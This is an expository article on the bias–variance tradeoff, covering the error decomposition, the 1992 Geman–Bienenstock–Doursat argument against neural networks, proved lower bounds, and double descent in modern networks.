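# The bias–variance tradeoff as a claimed limit on AI

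## The decomposition and the 1992 dilemma

The bias–variance tradeoff is an idea from statistics about why systems that learn from data make errors. Bias is how far a learner's answers are from the right answer on average, across all the data it might have seen. Variance is how much its answers change with the particular data it did see. When error is measured as squared distance from the right answer, the expected error is exactly the sum of the squared bias, the variance and some unpredictable noise. This bias–variance decomposition is a theorem. The tradeoff is the further claim that lowering bias raises variance and vice versa. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) used the tradeoff to argue that neural networks could not learn hard tasks such as vision from examples unless engineers first built much of the solution into them. The paper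 became highly influential, and the tradeoff became a standard part of machine-learning textbooks.

### Splitting the error

A training set D is a finite list of examples, each pairing an input x with a response y, such as a scanned digit and its label. An estimator, or learner, is a rule that turns any training set into a function f(x; D) for predicting y at new inputs. Responses usually vary even at a fixed x, so y = g(x) + ε, where g(x) is the average response at x and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². No predictor can have a smaller expected squared error than g, so the natural test of a learner is how close f is to g.

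Now imagine drawing many training sets of the same size and training afresh on each. At a given x the predictions f scatter around their own average; call it m. The bias is m − g. The variance is the average squared distance of f from m. To see how they combine, add and subtract m, then square:

f − g = (f − m) + (m − g)

(f − g)² = (f − m)² + 2(f − m)(m − g) + (m − g)²

Then average over training sets, writing E for that average. In the middle term m − g is the same number for every training set, so it comes outside the average and leaves 2(m − g) · E[f − m]. But m is the average of f, so the deviations of f from m average to zero and the cross term vanishes. What remains is

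E[(f − g)²] = (m − g)² + E[(f − m)²]

or squared bias plus variance. Predicting a fresh response y, and not g, adds σ². The noise in a new response is independent of the training data and has mean zero, so its cross term vanishes too.

These lines hold for any kind of learner that produces f. *ndscape* (2026) applies the same steps to the probabilities a classifier assigns to a class. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) notes, however, that the additive form is specific to squared loss, and that classification has analogous ideas but no universal three-term identity. The variance also depends on what one averages over. Two networks trained on identical data can differ because they started from different random weights, and the analyst has to state whether that scatter counts as variance.

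### Shrinking an average

Suppose the true mean of some quantity is 1 and each measurement of it has noise with variance 4. The sample mean of n measurements is unbiased and has variance 4/n. Multiplying it by a constant c gives an estimator with squared bias (1 − c)² and variance 4c²/n.

| c | Squared bias | Variance, n = 4 | Error, n = 4 | Variance, n = 400 | Error, n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
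| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.2525 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With four measurements, the unbiased choice, c = 1, has an error of 1, all from variance. Always answering zero gives the same error, all from bias. Halving the sample mean lowers the error to 0.5, with 0.25 from squared bias and 0.25 from variance.

The tradeoff appears as c moves between 0 and 1, where every reduction in bias increases variance. The identity holds at every c, including values where there is no tradeoff. For example, going from c = 1 to c = 1.5 increases both components, bringing their total to 2.5. The two ideas are easy to confuse. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls the tradeoff "a fundamental identity" one sentence after stating that reducing variance "often" increases bias, but only the decomposition is an identity.

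With 400 measurements, c = 1 gives an error of 0.01, and the best possible c, about 0.99, reduces that by only roughly 0.0001. The tradeoff still exists, but it barely affects the error. Halving the average of four measurements helped only because the true mean is close to zero. If the true mean had been 10, halving would have reduced the variance by 0.75 but added 25 in squared bias. The decision to shrink therefore relies on an assumption about the true mean, made before seeing the data.

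### Other things people call bias

A bet of this kind is an example of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Gordon and desJardins quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 used the word "bias" for anything, apart from agreement with the examples, that leads a learner to pick one general rule and not a different one. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) explains that learners need such a bias because infinitely many functions fit any finite data set perfectly, and most of them just memorize it and do badly on anything new.

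Inductive bias does not always produce statistical bias. A preference for straight lines lowers variance, and it produces no statistical bias if the truth is a straight line. If the truth is a curve, the learner's predictions are wrong even when averaged over many data sets. *How to Shift Bias* shows this for a simple learner whose inductive bias has an adjustable strength. Full strength minimizes variance whether or not the preference is correct, but it minimizes statistical bias only if the preference is correct and maximizes it otherwise.

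Statistical bias is different from prejudice. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes statistical bias as systematic distortion, as opposed to random error that balances out on average, and discusses unlawful discrimination separately. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the difference in average income between men and women as an example of historical bias in data. A model that predicted those incomes correctly on average for each sex would have no statistical bias but would reproduce the whole gap.

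### The argument of 1992

Around 1990, many researchers were excited about feedforward neural networks. These networks have layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an S-shaped function. Training by error backpropagation adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the squared error on the training set. Researchers hoped that engineers could stop writing rules for vision or speech and let a network discover them from examples. Geman and colleagues replied that such networks are nonparametric estimators, which assume no particular form for the answer. Statisticians already knew these estimators and their weaknesses well.

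They argue that a machine flexible enough to approximate almost any relation between inputs and outputs is therefore sensitive to chance features of its training data. Its variance is high, and only a very large training set brings it down. Faster or more parallel hardware doesn't help, because the shortage is of examples. The alternative is to restrict the machine to a small family of functions, which controls variance. But nobody knows the right family for the complicated problems people care about, so any particular restriction is likely to be wrong, and the machine will be highly biased.

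Geman and colleagues compared the tradeoff to a principle in physics, writing that it "makes for a kind of 'uncertainty principle'" and citing the statistician Ulf Grenander's 1951 work for the phrase. The comparison overstates what they showed. Heisenberg's principle is a theorem with a numerical floor, while their sentence begins "There is often a tradeoff" and they support it only by describing a mechanism. Averaging over neighboring data points smooths out noise, but it also blurs the real peaks and valleys of the function. This is a good reason to expect a tradeoff from smoothing, but it does not prove that every way of reducing variance must increase bias, though statisticians have proved floors for particular problems under stated assumptions.

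Defenders of neural networks could point out that many nonparametric methods are consistent, meaning that they converge on the best possible predictor as the training set grows without limit, whatever the task. Geman and colleagues accepted this but denied that it helped. Consistency requires the machine to become more flexible as data accumulate, so that bias goes to zero, but slowly enough that variance does too. Both vanish only in the infinite limit, and at any finite sample size even the best compromise between them may be far from optimal. Geman and colleagues gave the example of recognizing every legible handwritten character, in any style, size, orientation or lighting. A human can label all of them, so a perfect classifier exists and consistency theorems guarantee eventual convergence to it, but they wrote that a large enough training set "exists only in theory". They also cited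 mathematical bounds on the sample sizes needed, which were discouragingly large, but conceded that these were worst-case bounds and probably loose.

The other part of the argument concerns extrapolation. Images have so many dimensions that no realistic training set covers the possibilities, so a machine has to generalize to inputs unlike any in its training set. General-purpose methods do this by favoring continuous or simple solutions, which may not suit the task. Suppose the task is to classify points as above or below a sine wave, and all the training points come from one stretch of the wave. Given enough data, a method that copies the labels of nearby training points will produce a boundary near the horizontal axis far outside that stretch, where the true wave continues to oscillate. An estimator built from periodic functions could do better, but its designer would have supplied the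 periodicity.

Geman and colleagues therefore concluded that learning a complex task is "essentially impossible" unless engineers work out suitable biases beforehand and build them into the machine. An obvious objection is that brains learn complex tasks, and children often remember a new word after hearing it once or twice. Geman and colleagues answered that brains are not general-purpose learners, and that evolution and development have presumably supplied them with the right biases.

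They thought flexible methods could be useful for some problems. At General Motors, a decision-tree method trained on 470 examples with 80 process variables had helped cut the scrap rate in an engine-casting process by over 75%. Lenders could learn from many thousands of past loans, each described by about 20 variables. But the casting problem only required finding one safe region of settings, and the loan problem had plenty of data for its size. They argued that vision and speech required more than finding one such region and had too little data for their size.

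### What the experiments measured

The experiments compared neural networks with two older methods. A k-nearest-neighbor learner predicts the average response of the k training examples closest to the new input. With k = 1, the prediction is the response of the single closest example, including any noise in it. If k equals the size of the training set, the learner predicts the overall average for every input, and that average hardly changes from one training set to the next. A Parzen-window learner averages over all examples but weights closer ones more heavily, and a bandwidth controls how fast the weight falls with distance.

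The artificial task was to classify points as above or below a sine wave. The points lay in a rectangle 12 units wide and 3 high, and the correct output was 0.9 above the curve and −0.9 below it. In a harder, ambiguous version, each point was randomly displaced by up to one unit before labeling, so points near the curve could fall in either class. Each training set had 100 points, 50 per class. Because Geman and colleagues knew the true g exactly, they could train a learner on 100 independent training sets and estimate its bias and variance directly.

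As k rose from 1 to 10, bias went up and variance went down, which is the textbook pattern. The best k was two or three on the clear-cut task and eight or nine on the ambiguous one, where there was more noise to average away. The networks showed a similar tradeoff as the number of hidden units (the units between input and output) increased. Fifteen hidden units were best for the clear-cut task and one was best for the ambiguous task. With five hidden units on the ambiguous task, variance contributed roughly 0.13 to the error and squared bias about 0.05.

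For a more realistic test, they took 1,200 handwritten digits from 12 people, each a black-and-white grid of 16 by 16 pixels, and made the problem harder by flipping each pixel with probability 0.2. They held out 600 digits for testing and drew training sets of 200 from the rest, using 100 sets for the nearest-neighbor and Parzen-window learners and 50 for most of the networks. Any two training sets shared about a third of their digits on average, so the measured variance is probably lower than it would have been with entirely new data for each set. For the nearest-neighbor and Parzen-window learners, bias rose and variance fell as smoothing increased.

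The results for the networks were less tidy, and they depended on training time as well as size. In a network with four hidden units, bias fell and variance rose with training. Total error was lowest after about 100 iterations, although the fit to the training set kept improving well beyond that. So when Geman and colleagues varied the number of hidden units, up to 24, they stopped training each network when its total error was lowest. As they expected, bias fell with size and variance broadly rose, but variance dipped again among the largest networks. They acknowledged that the effects were "not perfectly demonstrated" and attributed this to incomplete convergence and perhaps to stopping early.

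That may be right, but it also means that the curve for network size does not isolate the effect of size, because the stopping point changed too. The lowest error any network reached was about 2 on the paper's scale, or roughly 40% of digits misclassified, and the results for the largest size came from only 10 training runs. The evidence that variance rises as k falls or the bandwidth narrows is much stronger than the evidence that it keeps rising as networks grow, but the pessimism about neural networks depended on the second claim. Far larger networks later contradicted the classical curve.

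### Building the bias in

In a last experiment, on the digits without the pixel noise, Geman and colleagues tested the recommended remedy. Their earlier nearest-neighbor tests had measured the distance between images by Hamming distance, which counts the pixels that differ. That distance may be large even between a "7" and the same "7" moved slightly to the left. They replaced it with an elastic-matching distance, which measures how far one pattern must be deformed to turn it into the other. Shifts add nothing to this distance, and small distortions add little. At their best settings, the Hamming version and the backpropagation network performed almost identically. The elastic version did significantly better than either, using the same simple learning rule as the Hamming version.

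Geman and colleagues described this as introducing "a very significant bias" and so controlling variance better. In the vocabulary above, this is inductive bias. They considered such a bias harmless if the restricted family still contains the right function, or a good approximation to it, and in that case statistical bias need not rise at all. This gets around the tradeoff on any one task but makes the learner worse at others. For example, a learner that ignores position is a poor choice where position carries the meaning. The difficulty then lies in knowing which assumptions are safe, and Geman and colleagues wrote that in many cases designing the right biases "amounts to solving the problem".

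### The forecast and the claim underneath it

In their abstract, Geman and colleagues called the feedforward networks of the time "largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception and machine learning". That was defensible for the networks and data sets of 1991. Their summary also predicted that recognizing generic objects in real scenes would take complex machinery, and that learning this machinery from examples was "for all practical matters, not feasible" because it would need too many of them. That forecast failed, and networks trained by backpropagation now routinely recognize objects and transcribe speech. Training sets grew far beyond anything the paper treated as practical, and variance did not keep climbing with network size. The forecast was not wrong about everything, because some of the successful image networks did have useful structure built in, of a kind the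 paper had praised in early work on reading zip codes. But that structure was still very general compared with the hard-wired categories Geman and colleagues thought necessary.

The claim that learning needs inductive bias still holds, and the success of neural networks could not refute it. A finite set of examples is compatible with endless different answers at inputs outside the set, so a learner that generalizes at all favors some of those answers over others. Geman and colleagues overreached when they concluded from this that people must design a preference for each particular problem. Hellström and colleagues list the optimization algorithm, the learning rate and the stopping rule among the choices that affect which function a network learns. For example, stopping the training of the four-unit digit network of 1992 after about 100 steps improved its predictions, and that choice used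 no knowledge about the shapes of digits.

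## When the tradeoff is a proved impossibility

Geman and colleagues wrote that learning a complex task without the right built-in structure is "essentially impossible", but they did not prove it. Researchers have proved many other limits on AI. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed the ones they considered important, mainly with safety in mind, and did not include the bias–variance tradeoff.

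### What the survey lists

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility results into five categories, according to what stands in the way:

- Deduction: nobody can establish certain facts by proof. For example, no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever do harm.
- Indistinguishability: different causes produce identical observations, so even unlimited data cannot separate them. A person's behavior, for instance, fits many combinations of preferences and ways of planning.
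- Induction: finite experience fits many models that disagree about new cases.
- Tradeoffs: several criteria matter, and no option is best on all of them at once.
- Intractability: a solution exists in principle but takes too much time, memory or some other resource.

The best-known entry under tradeoffs is Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule can combine people's rankings of three or more options while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. The others concern population ethics, the alignment of AI with competing values, and conflicting definitions of fairness. The text also mentions a theorem about clustering, or sorting data into groups. A 2022 revision added Brcic and Yampolskiy's own result, "misaligned embodiment", which says that if someone accidentally copies a self-interested agent, neither copy can perfectly control the other. The bias–variance tradeoff is missing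 from both versions and from the journal version, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2024). Brcic and Yampolskiy explain that they left out many machine learning theorems because the theorems were too narrow in scope.

The most closely related results in the survey are David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, which it lists under induction. They show that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average when every possible problem gets equal weight. Suppose a learner has to label three new pictures as cats or dogs. If all eight possible sets of labels are equally likely whatever the training examples were, any set of guesses gets 1.5 right on average. A learner can do better only if some answers are more likely than others and it favors the more likely ones.

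The survey sums this up with a line from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, "there is no learning without bias". He meant inductive bias, so the theorems support the part of the 1992 argument that still holds, but they give no reason to expect that reducing statistical bias will increase variance.

No serious work seems to present the bias–variance tradeoff itself as a limit on AI safety. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that humans cannot fully control advanced AI, but the survey classes the proof of uncontrollability as a deduction result because it relies on self-reference, as Gödel's incompleteness theorems do. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) reviews impossibility results about alignment and names problems with combining people's preferences and with specifying rewards. *The Alignment Trap*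 (2025) argues that, among other barriers, safety guarantees become "statistically unlearnable" as AI grows more capable. That is a statistical claim, but being unable to learn something is different from having to trade bias for variance.

Yampolskiy quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distinguishes two uses of "impossible." Sometimes people have a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and sometimes they mean "I can't see any way to do that." The 1992 paper used the word in the second sense, but statisticians have proved versions of the tradeoff that are impossible to avoid in the first sense.

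### From an identity to a theorem

The bias–variance decomposition alone does not rule out an estimator with zero bias and zero variance. If the true value happens to be 1, an estimator that always returns 1 has neither bias nor variance, but it would be biased for any other true value. A theorem about the tradeoff therefore has to cover a range of possible true values, because the estimator must be chosen without knowing which one is correct.

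The Cramér–Rao bound, from the 1940s, does this for a single unknown number θ:

V(θ) ≥ (1 + B′(θ))² / F(θ)

Here V is the estimator's variance when the true value is θ, B is its bias, and B′ is the rate at which the bias changes with θ. F is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of the data changes with θ. For n measurements with normally distributed noise of variance 4, F is n/4.

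The shrinkage estimator, which multiplies the sample mean by c, meets this bound exactly. Its average value is cθ, so its bias is (c − 1)θ and B′ is c − 1. Since 1 + B′ = c, the bound is 4c²/n, which equals the estimator's variance. No estimator with the same bias at every θ can have less variance.

The bound depends on the slope of the bias, not its size. Adding 3 to every answer creates a large bias but doesn't reduce the variance, because the slope stays at zero. Bias reduces variance only when it pulls the answers for different truths closer together. An estimator can do this with little bias over a narrow range of truths but not over a wide one. Suppose the bias stays between −b and b. If its slope were −1/2 or steeper everywhere, even a bias that started at b would reach −b within a range of length 4b. So any longer range contains a truth where the slope is above −1/2, and the variance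 there is at least 1/(4F).

This limit is real but mild, because the unbiased sample mean quickly becomes accurate as n grows. The bound also requires the data to depend smoothly on θ, so it does not apply to many of the complicated problems where the tradeoff matters most.

### When the data can barely tell two truths apart

*On Lower Bounds for the Bias-Variance Trade-Off* (Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber, 2020) replaces the slope with a comparison between two possible truths. In a made-up example, a water sample contains either 0 or 1 milligram of a contaminant. A crude sensor sounds an alarm for 1% of clean samples and 2% of contaminated ones, and an estimator must guess the amount from a single reading.

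The estimator is unbiased in both cases only if its answers average 0 for clean samples and 1 for contaminated ones. The only way to achieve this is to answer 99 when the alarm sounds and −1 when it does not, which gives a variance of 99 for clean samples. Always answering 0.5 removes the variance but leaves a bias of 0.5 in both cases. If the bias may be at most 0.25, the two averages must still differ by at least 0.5, so the variance for clean samples is at least about 25.

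The general argument has the same steps:

1. If the bias is at most b under both truths, the estimator's average answer lies within b of each truth when that truth holds. When the truths are at least 4b apart, the average answers must differ by at least half the distance between them.
2. The estimator sees only the data. If both truths produce nearly the same data, its average answer can move that far only if it gives extreme answers to the few data sets that are noticeably more common under one truth than the other.
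3. Extreme answers to rare data sets mean high variance.

To make this exact, write X for the estimator's answer and P and Q for the distributions of the data under the two truths. Let p and q be the probabilities they give to a particular data set. Weighting each data set by q/p turns an average under P into an average under Q, so

E_Q[X] − E_P[X] = E_P[(X − E_P[X]) · (q/p − 1)]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the square of an average product to the product of the average squares. This gives

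(E_Q[X] − E_P[X])² ≤ Var_P(X) · χ²

where χ² is the average of (q/p − 1)² under P. It is zero when the two truths produce identical data and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For the sensor it is about 0.0101, and dividing 1 by that gives the variance of 99.

The mathematician chooses which two truths to compare. If they are further apart, the average answer must move further, but they are usually easier to distinguish using the data. The strongest bound comes from balancing the two effects.

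### Estimating a curve at one point

The central example closely resembles the problems Geman and colleagues had in mind. An estimator has to estimate a curve's height at one chosen point from n noisy measurements spread along the curve. The only assumption about the curve is that it is smooth to some degree.

The lower bound comes from comparing a flat curve with one that is flat except for a small bump at the chosen point. If an estimator's bias is at most b, a bump whose height is a large enough multiple of b forces its average answer to move by an amount proportional to b. If the only restriction is on how steep the curve can be, the bump's width can also be proportional to b. With n measurements, the evidence that the bump exists is roughly the number of measurements that fall on it times its squared height, which is proportional to n · b · b², or nb³. Dividing the squared movement,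 which is proportional to b², by this evidence gives a variance of at least some constant times 1/(nb). Permitting less bias raises this minimum variance because a smaller bump reduces the evidence faster than it reduces the squared movement.

The theorem that Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber proved makes this precise for a standard continuous version of the problem:

(worst-case bias)^(1/β) × (worst-case variance) ≥ γ/n

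"Worst-case" means the largest value over all curves in the permitted class. β measures smoothness, and γ is a constant that depends on β and R, where R caps the size of the curve and its rates of change. The theorem requires R to be greater than 1 and the worst-case bias to be less than 1. Without such conditions, an estimator that ignores the data and always answers zero could violate the bound, because it has no variance.

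When β = 1, the curve's greatest height plus its greatest steepness can be at most R. For R = 10, the formula gives γ = 1.62. The table shows how low the worst-case variance could be if each measurement has noise of variance 1.

| Worst-case bias | Squared | Variance floor, n = 1,000 | Variance floor, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0081 | 0.0000081 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0162 | 0.0000162 |
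| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0324 | 0.0000324 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.162 | 0.000162 |

With 1,000 measurements, cutting the bias from 0.1 to 0.01 removes 0.0099 of squared bias but raises the variance floor by about 0.146. A simple method comes fairly close to this floor. Averaging all the measurements within a distance h of the point gives a variance of 1/(2nh) and a bias of up to about 5h, so their product is about 2.5/n. For smoother curves, the floor rises more slowly as the bias falls. When β = 2, halving the bias raises the floor by only about 40%.

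Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber credit the first major theorem of this kind to the statistician Mark Low. In 1995 Low studied the problem of estimating a single feature of a curve, such as its height at a point, and worked out the smallest worst-case bias that any estimator can have for a given worst-case variance. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber added the stronger result that if an estimator keeps its worst-case bias about as small as the best methods do, its variance cannot fall below a certain level for any curve that is not too close to the edge of the permitted class. So an estimator that rounds small answers down to zero cannot get much lower variance on flat curves and still keep its bias that small everywhere.

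They also proved a floor for estimating the whole curve. This was harder because some estimators, such as James–Stein, have both low bias and low variance at particular true values. James–Stein shrinks many estimates toward zero together. For 100 unknown values, each measured with noise of variance 1/n, the plain measurements have a total error of 100/n. The James–Stein error is never larger than that, and it is at most 2/n when all the true values are zero. A floor that covers every estimator therefore has to concern the worst case over the possible true values.

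### Where the floor applies

Models with a fixed, small number of parameters typically don't face this kind of tradeoff. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber attribute the difference to the amount of data per parameter. With n measurements and p parameters, there are n/p measurements per parameter, which is plenty when p is small. A curve that could take almost any shape has in effect infinitely many parameters. An estimator of its height at one point has to use measurements from neighboring points, where the height may be different, which creates bias.

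Problems with many parameters, most of them zero, are in between. Suppose there are n noisy numbers and at most s of the true values behind them are nonzero, with s far smaller than √n. Any estimator whose worst-case error has the best possible rate must have a squared bias of the order of s · log n. Its variance can be smaller, of the order of s, so the two don't have to balance as they do for smooth curves. But if the total variance stays below s/2 for every such set of true values, the worst-case bias is infinite. When the aim is only to estimate the sum of the squared true values, an unbiased estimator achieves the best rate once s reaches the order of √n.

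The theorems also assume that the estimator's designer knows in advance how smooth the curve is, or how many values are nonzero. Designers rarely know this, and methods that have to work it out from the data have extra bias, which these theorems do not measure.

Within their assumptions, however, the theorems cover every possible method, including overparameterized models, which have more adjustable parameters than they need to fit their training data exactly. The argument about two truths doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because a network with a billion weights is still a rule that turns data into an answer. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber accept that in such models the parameter count no longer tracks bias and variance in the textbook way, but deny that the tradeoff goes away. *Lower bounds for the trade-off between bias and mean absolute deviation* (Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber,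 2023) extends the result for a single point to another measure of scatter, the average absolute distance from the mean or median, which gives less weight to extreme answers.

A larger network can have both less bias and less variance than a smaller one without violating the proved lower bound. The bound forces a tradeoff only on methods that have already reached it. An estimator that discards half its measurements, for example, can lower its variance without increasing its bias by using all of them. So an experiment in which bias and variance both fall doesn't refute the theorem. A method can also trade one for the other without having reached the bound.

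More data can also lower both bias and variance. In the table, going from 1,000 measurements to a million lowers every variance floor by a factor of 1,000. If some of that reduction is traded for lower bias, the best achievable error for β = 1 falls by a factor of about 100.

When inputs have many dimensions, adding data reduces error much more slowly. The bump calculation extends to this case, though the extension is rough and isn't one of the theorems above. With d inputs, a bump whose width is proportional to b in every direction fills a volume proportional to b^d, so the variance floor grows like 1/(n · b^d). With ten inputs, halving the bias raises the floor about a thousandfold. An image has thousands of pixels, so the pessimism of 1992 would have been justified if learners could rely only on smoothness. Networks that recognize objects must be using much more structure than smoothness.

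### Measured against the survey's definition

Brcic and Yampolskiy do not discuss these theorems, but the result for smooth curves appears to fit their definition of a tradeoff limit. For a fixed number of measurements, an estimator can have no variance if it ignores the data, or very little bias if it averages over a very narrow window, but no estimator can achieve both. The general claim that lowering bias raises variance does not qualify, because it is false for many methods and problems.

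Adding data lowers the floor in this result toward zero, whereas adding voters does not remove the conflict in Arrow's theorem. In this respect the result resembles the survey's intractability results, with data as the scarce resource.

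## What double descent changed

The proved lower bounds do not depend on model size. But most people who learn about the tradeoff learn it as a rule about size, and later experiments contradicted that rule.

### The U-shaped curve

Textbooks usually plot test error, meaning error on new examples, against the number of parameters in a model. Adding parameters lowers bias and raises variance, so test error falls and then rises in a U shape. The practical advice is to choose the model size at the bottom of the U and to distrust a model that fits its training data perfectly. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote a standard textbook's warning that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data".

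The decomposition does not imply this curve, which needs the further assumption that variance keeps rising with size.

Evidence against that assumption appeared early. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, trained networks to recognize ten people from five photographs each. The largest network had 18,210 parameters, or 364 for every training image, and it made the fewest errors on new photographs. Training all the networks twice as long barely changed the results. Lawrence and colleagues thought larger networks were simply easier to train, and they still recommended using as few parameters as possible. But the test set had only 50 images, and even the smallest network had 156 parameters per training image, so the experiment covered only one end of the curve.

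Caruana, Lawrence and Giles (2000), in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, tested networks with 2 to 800 hidden units on seven problems, including steering a car from camera images. The training sets had 100 to 1,000 examples. They used early stopping, which ends training when performance on new examples is best. Oversized networks did worse on only three problems, and by so little that it took many runs to confirm the difference. Making a network slightly too small did more harm than making it far too large.

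To find out why, they followed an 800-unit network through training on one of the problems. Its predictions first came closest to those of the best 10-unit network, then the best 25-unit network, and then progressively larger ones. Stopping early therefore gave the large network a solution much like a small network's. This suggested that the number of parameters was a poor guide to how flexibly a trained network behaves, but it didn't show what would happen if training continued until the network fit its training data perfectly.

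### Error that falls twice

Belkin and colleagues traced the curve past that point and named its shape "double descent". Their simplest model was a two-layer network whose first layer kept its random starting weights, so training adjusted only the output weights. They trained it on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. As they added random features (the outputs of the first layer), test error followed a U, rising to a peak at 10,000 features. At this size, called the interpolation threshold, the model could first fit its training data exactly, but it classified new digits no better than chance. With still more features, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U.

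An ordinary network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, produced a similar curve. The network had to fit ten output values per digit, one for each class, so the threshold came at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. Below the threshold, Belkin and colleagues started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one. Without this step the results were noisier, but both descents were still visible.

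Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the effect in modern networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave 15% of the training images random wrong labels and trained for 4,000 passes through the data. As the networks became wider, test error fell, rose to a peak where the networks could just fit the training set, and fell again.

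With correct labels, the error on CIFAR-10 leveled off near the threshold instead of peaking, but it still peaked on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Nakkiran and colleagues believe that wrong labels strengthen the effect by making the data harder for the model to represent, and that randomness itself is not essential.

"Deep Double Descent" also showed that more training data can hurt. For some sizes of Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, training on 18,000 samples gave worse results at translating German into English than training on 4,000. Fitting more data takes a larger model, so the extra samples moved the peak in test error toward larger sizes. A model well past the peak with 4,000 samples could be close to it with 18,000.

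Training time has a similar effect. With noisy labels, the test error of a large network could fall, rise and fall again during training. Nakkiran and colleagues explained this pattern and the two others with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. They expect that raising this number may increase test error when it is close to the number of training examples. The hypothesis is informal because they have no principled definition of "almost perfectly" or "close". Stopping training at the best moment removed most of the effects. A peak in test error remained in at least one case, on CIFAR-100 with correct labels, but they found no case where more data hurt when they used early stopping.

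### One solution, then many

Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. The model predicts the response as a weighted sum of p inputs, so it has p coefficients to learn from n training examples. When p is less than n, noise usually makes an exact fit impossible, and the coefficients are chosen to minimize the squared error. When p equals n, exactly one set of coefficients fits the data. When p is greater than n, infinitely many sets fit, and the minimum-norm rule picks the one whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum. Gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients step by step to reduce the error, reaches the same solution if it starts from zero.

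Suppose there is only one training example. With one input x and true coefficient β, the response is y = βx + ε, and the only exact fit is

y/x = β + ε/x

If the single input x is 0.1, noise of 1 moves the estimated coefficient by 10. If the example instead has 100 inputs, each with mean zero and variance 1, the minimum-norm solution spreads the adjustment over all of them, and noise of 1 moves the whole set of coefficients by a distance of only about 0.1. But one example gives information about only one direction out of 100, so on average the estimate misses 99% of the squared length of the true coefficients.

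Adding training examples can also increase test error. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) explains that when the number of examples is just below the number of parameters, a new example is mostly a combination of earlier ones, with only a small component in a new direction. Fitting it exactly requires dividing by that small component, which magnifies the noise.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give formulas for the error when n and p are both large. The inputs are independent with variance 1, σ² is the noise variance, and r² is the sum of the squared true coefficients. Leaving out the noise in new responses, the error is

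σ² · p/(n − p) when p < n

r² · (1 − n/p) + σ² · n/(p − n) when p > n

Below the threshold, all of this error is variance. Above it, the first term is squared bias and the second is variance. The table uses σ² = 1 and r² = 5.

| Parameters per example (p/n) | Squared bias | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
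| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

Past the threshold, the tradeoff runs in the opposite direction from the textbook one, with bias rising and variance falling as the model grows. Variance falls because the model spreads its fit to the noise over more coefficients. Bias rises because the n examples cover a smaller share of the p directions as p increases.

These formulas hold the training inputs fixed and average only over the noise. If the inputs also vary from one training set to the next, as in the usual definition of bias, some of the squared bias becomes variance. Nakkiran's formulas for that case give a squared bias of 1.25 and a variance of 2.25 at p/n = 2, and the total is still 3.5.

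The formulas also show that more data can increase the error. With 1,000 parameters, σ² = 0.01 and r² = 1, the error is about 0.19 at 900 examples and about 1 at 990. At 1,100 examples, past the threshold, it falls to 0.1.

This simple model reproduces the peak but not the advantage of very large models, because its error is lowest at small p/n. Every added parameter comes with a new input that affects the response, so enlarging the model also changes the problem. Hastie and colleagues found the advantage in more realistic versions. If the model lacks inputs that affect the response, adding some of them can lower bias even past the threshold. If the inputs are many noisy readings of a few hidden quantities, the error can keep falling as p grows without limit.

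The peak is also avoidable. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large coefficients, so it no longer fits the training data exactly. Hastie and colleagues showed that, with the best penalty, it is at least as accurate as the minimum-norm solution at every ratio of p to n. In one of their settings, ridge regression's error is lowest near the threshold, where the minimum-norm solution does worst.

### Measured bias and variance

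Total error alone cannot show whether neural networks escape the tradeoff. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that error can fall while variance rises, as long as bias falls faster. Researchers therefore had to measure bias and variance separately, as Geman and colleagues had done in 1992.

Doubts about the 1992 network measurements prompted Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) to measure bias and variance in networks with one hidden layer, in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*. For each width, they trained 50 networks on different resamplings of the training data. Both bias and variance fell as the networks became wider, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs. The same happened with only 100 training digits.

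They also split the variance by source. The part due to the choice of training data rose slowly with width and then leveled off. The part due to randomness in training, such as the random starting weights, fell enough to lower the total. The resampled training sets shared many examples, so the estimate of the part due to the choice of training data is probably too low.

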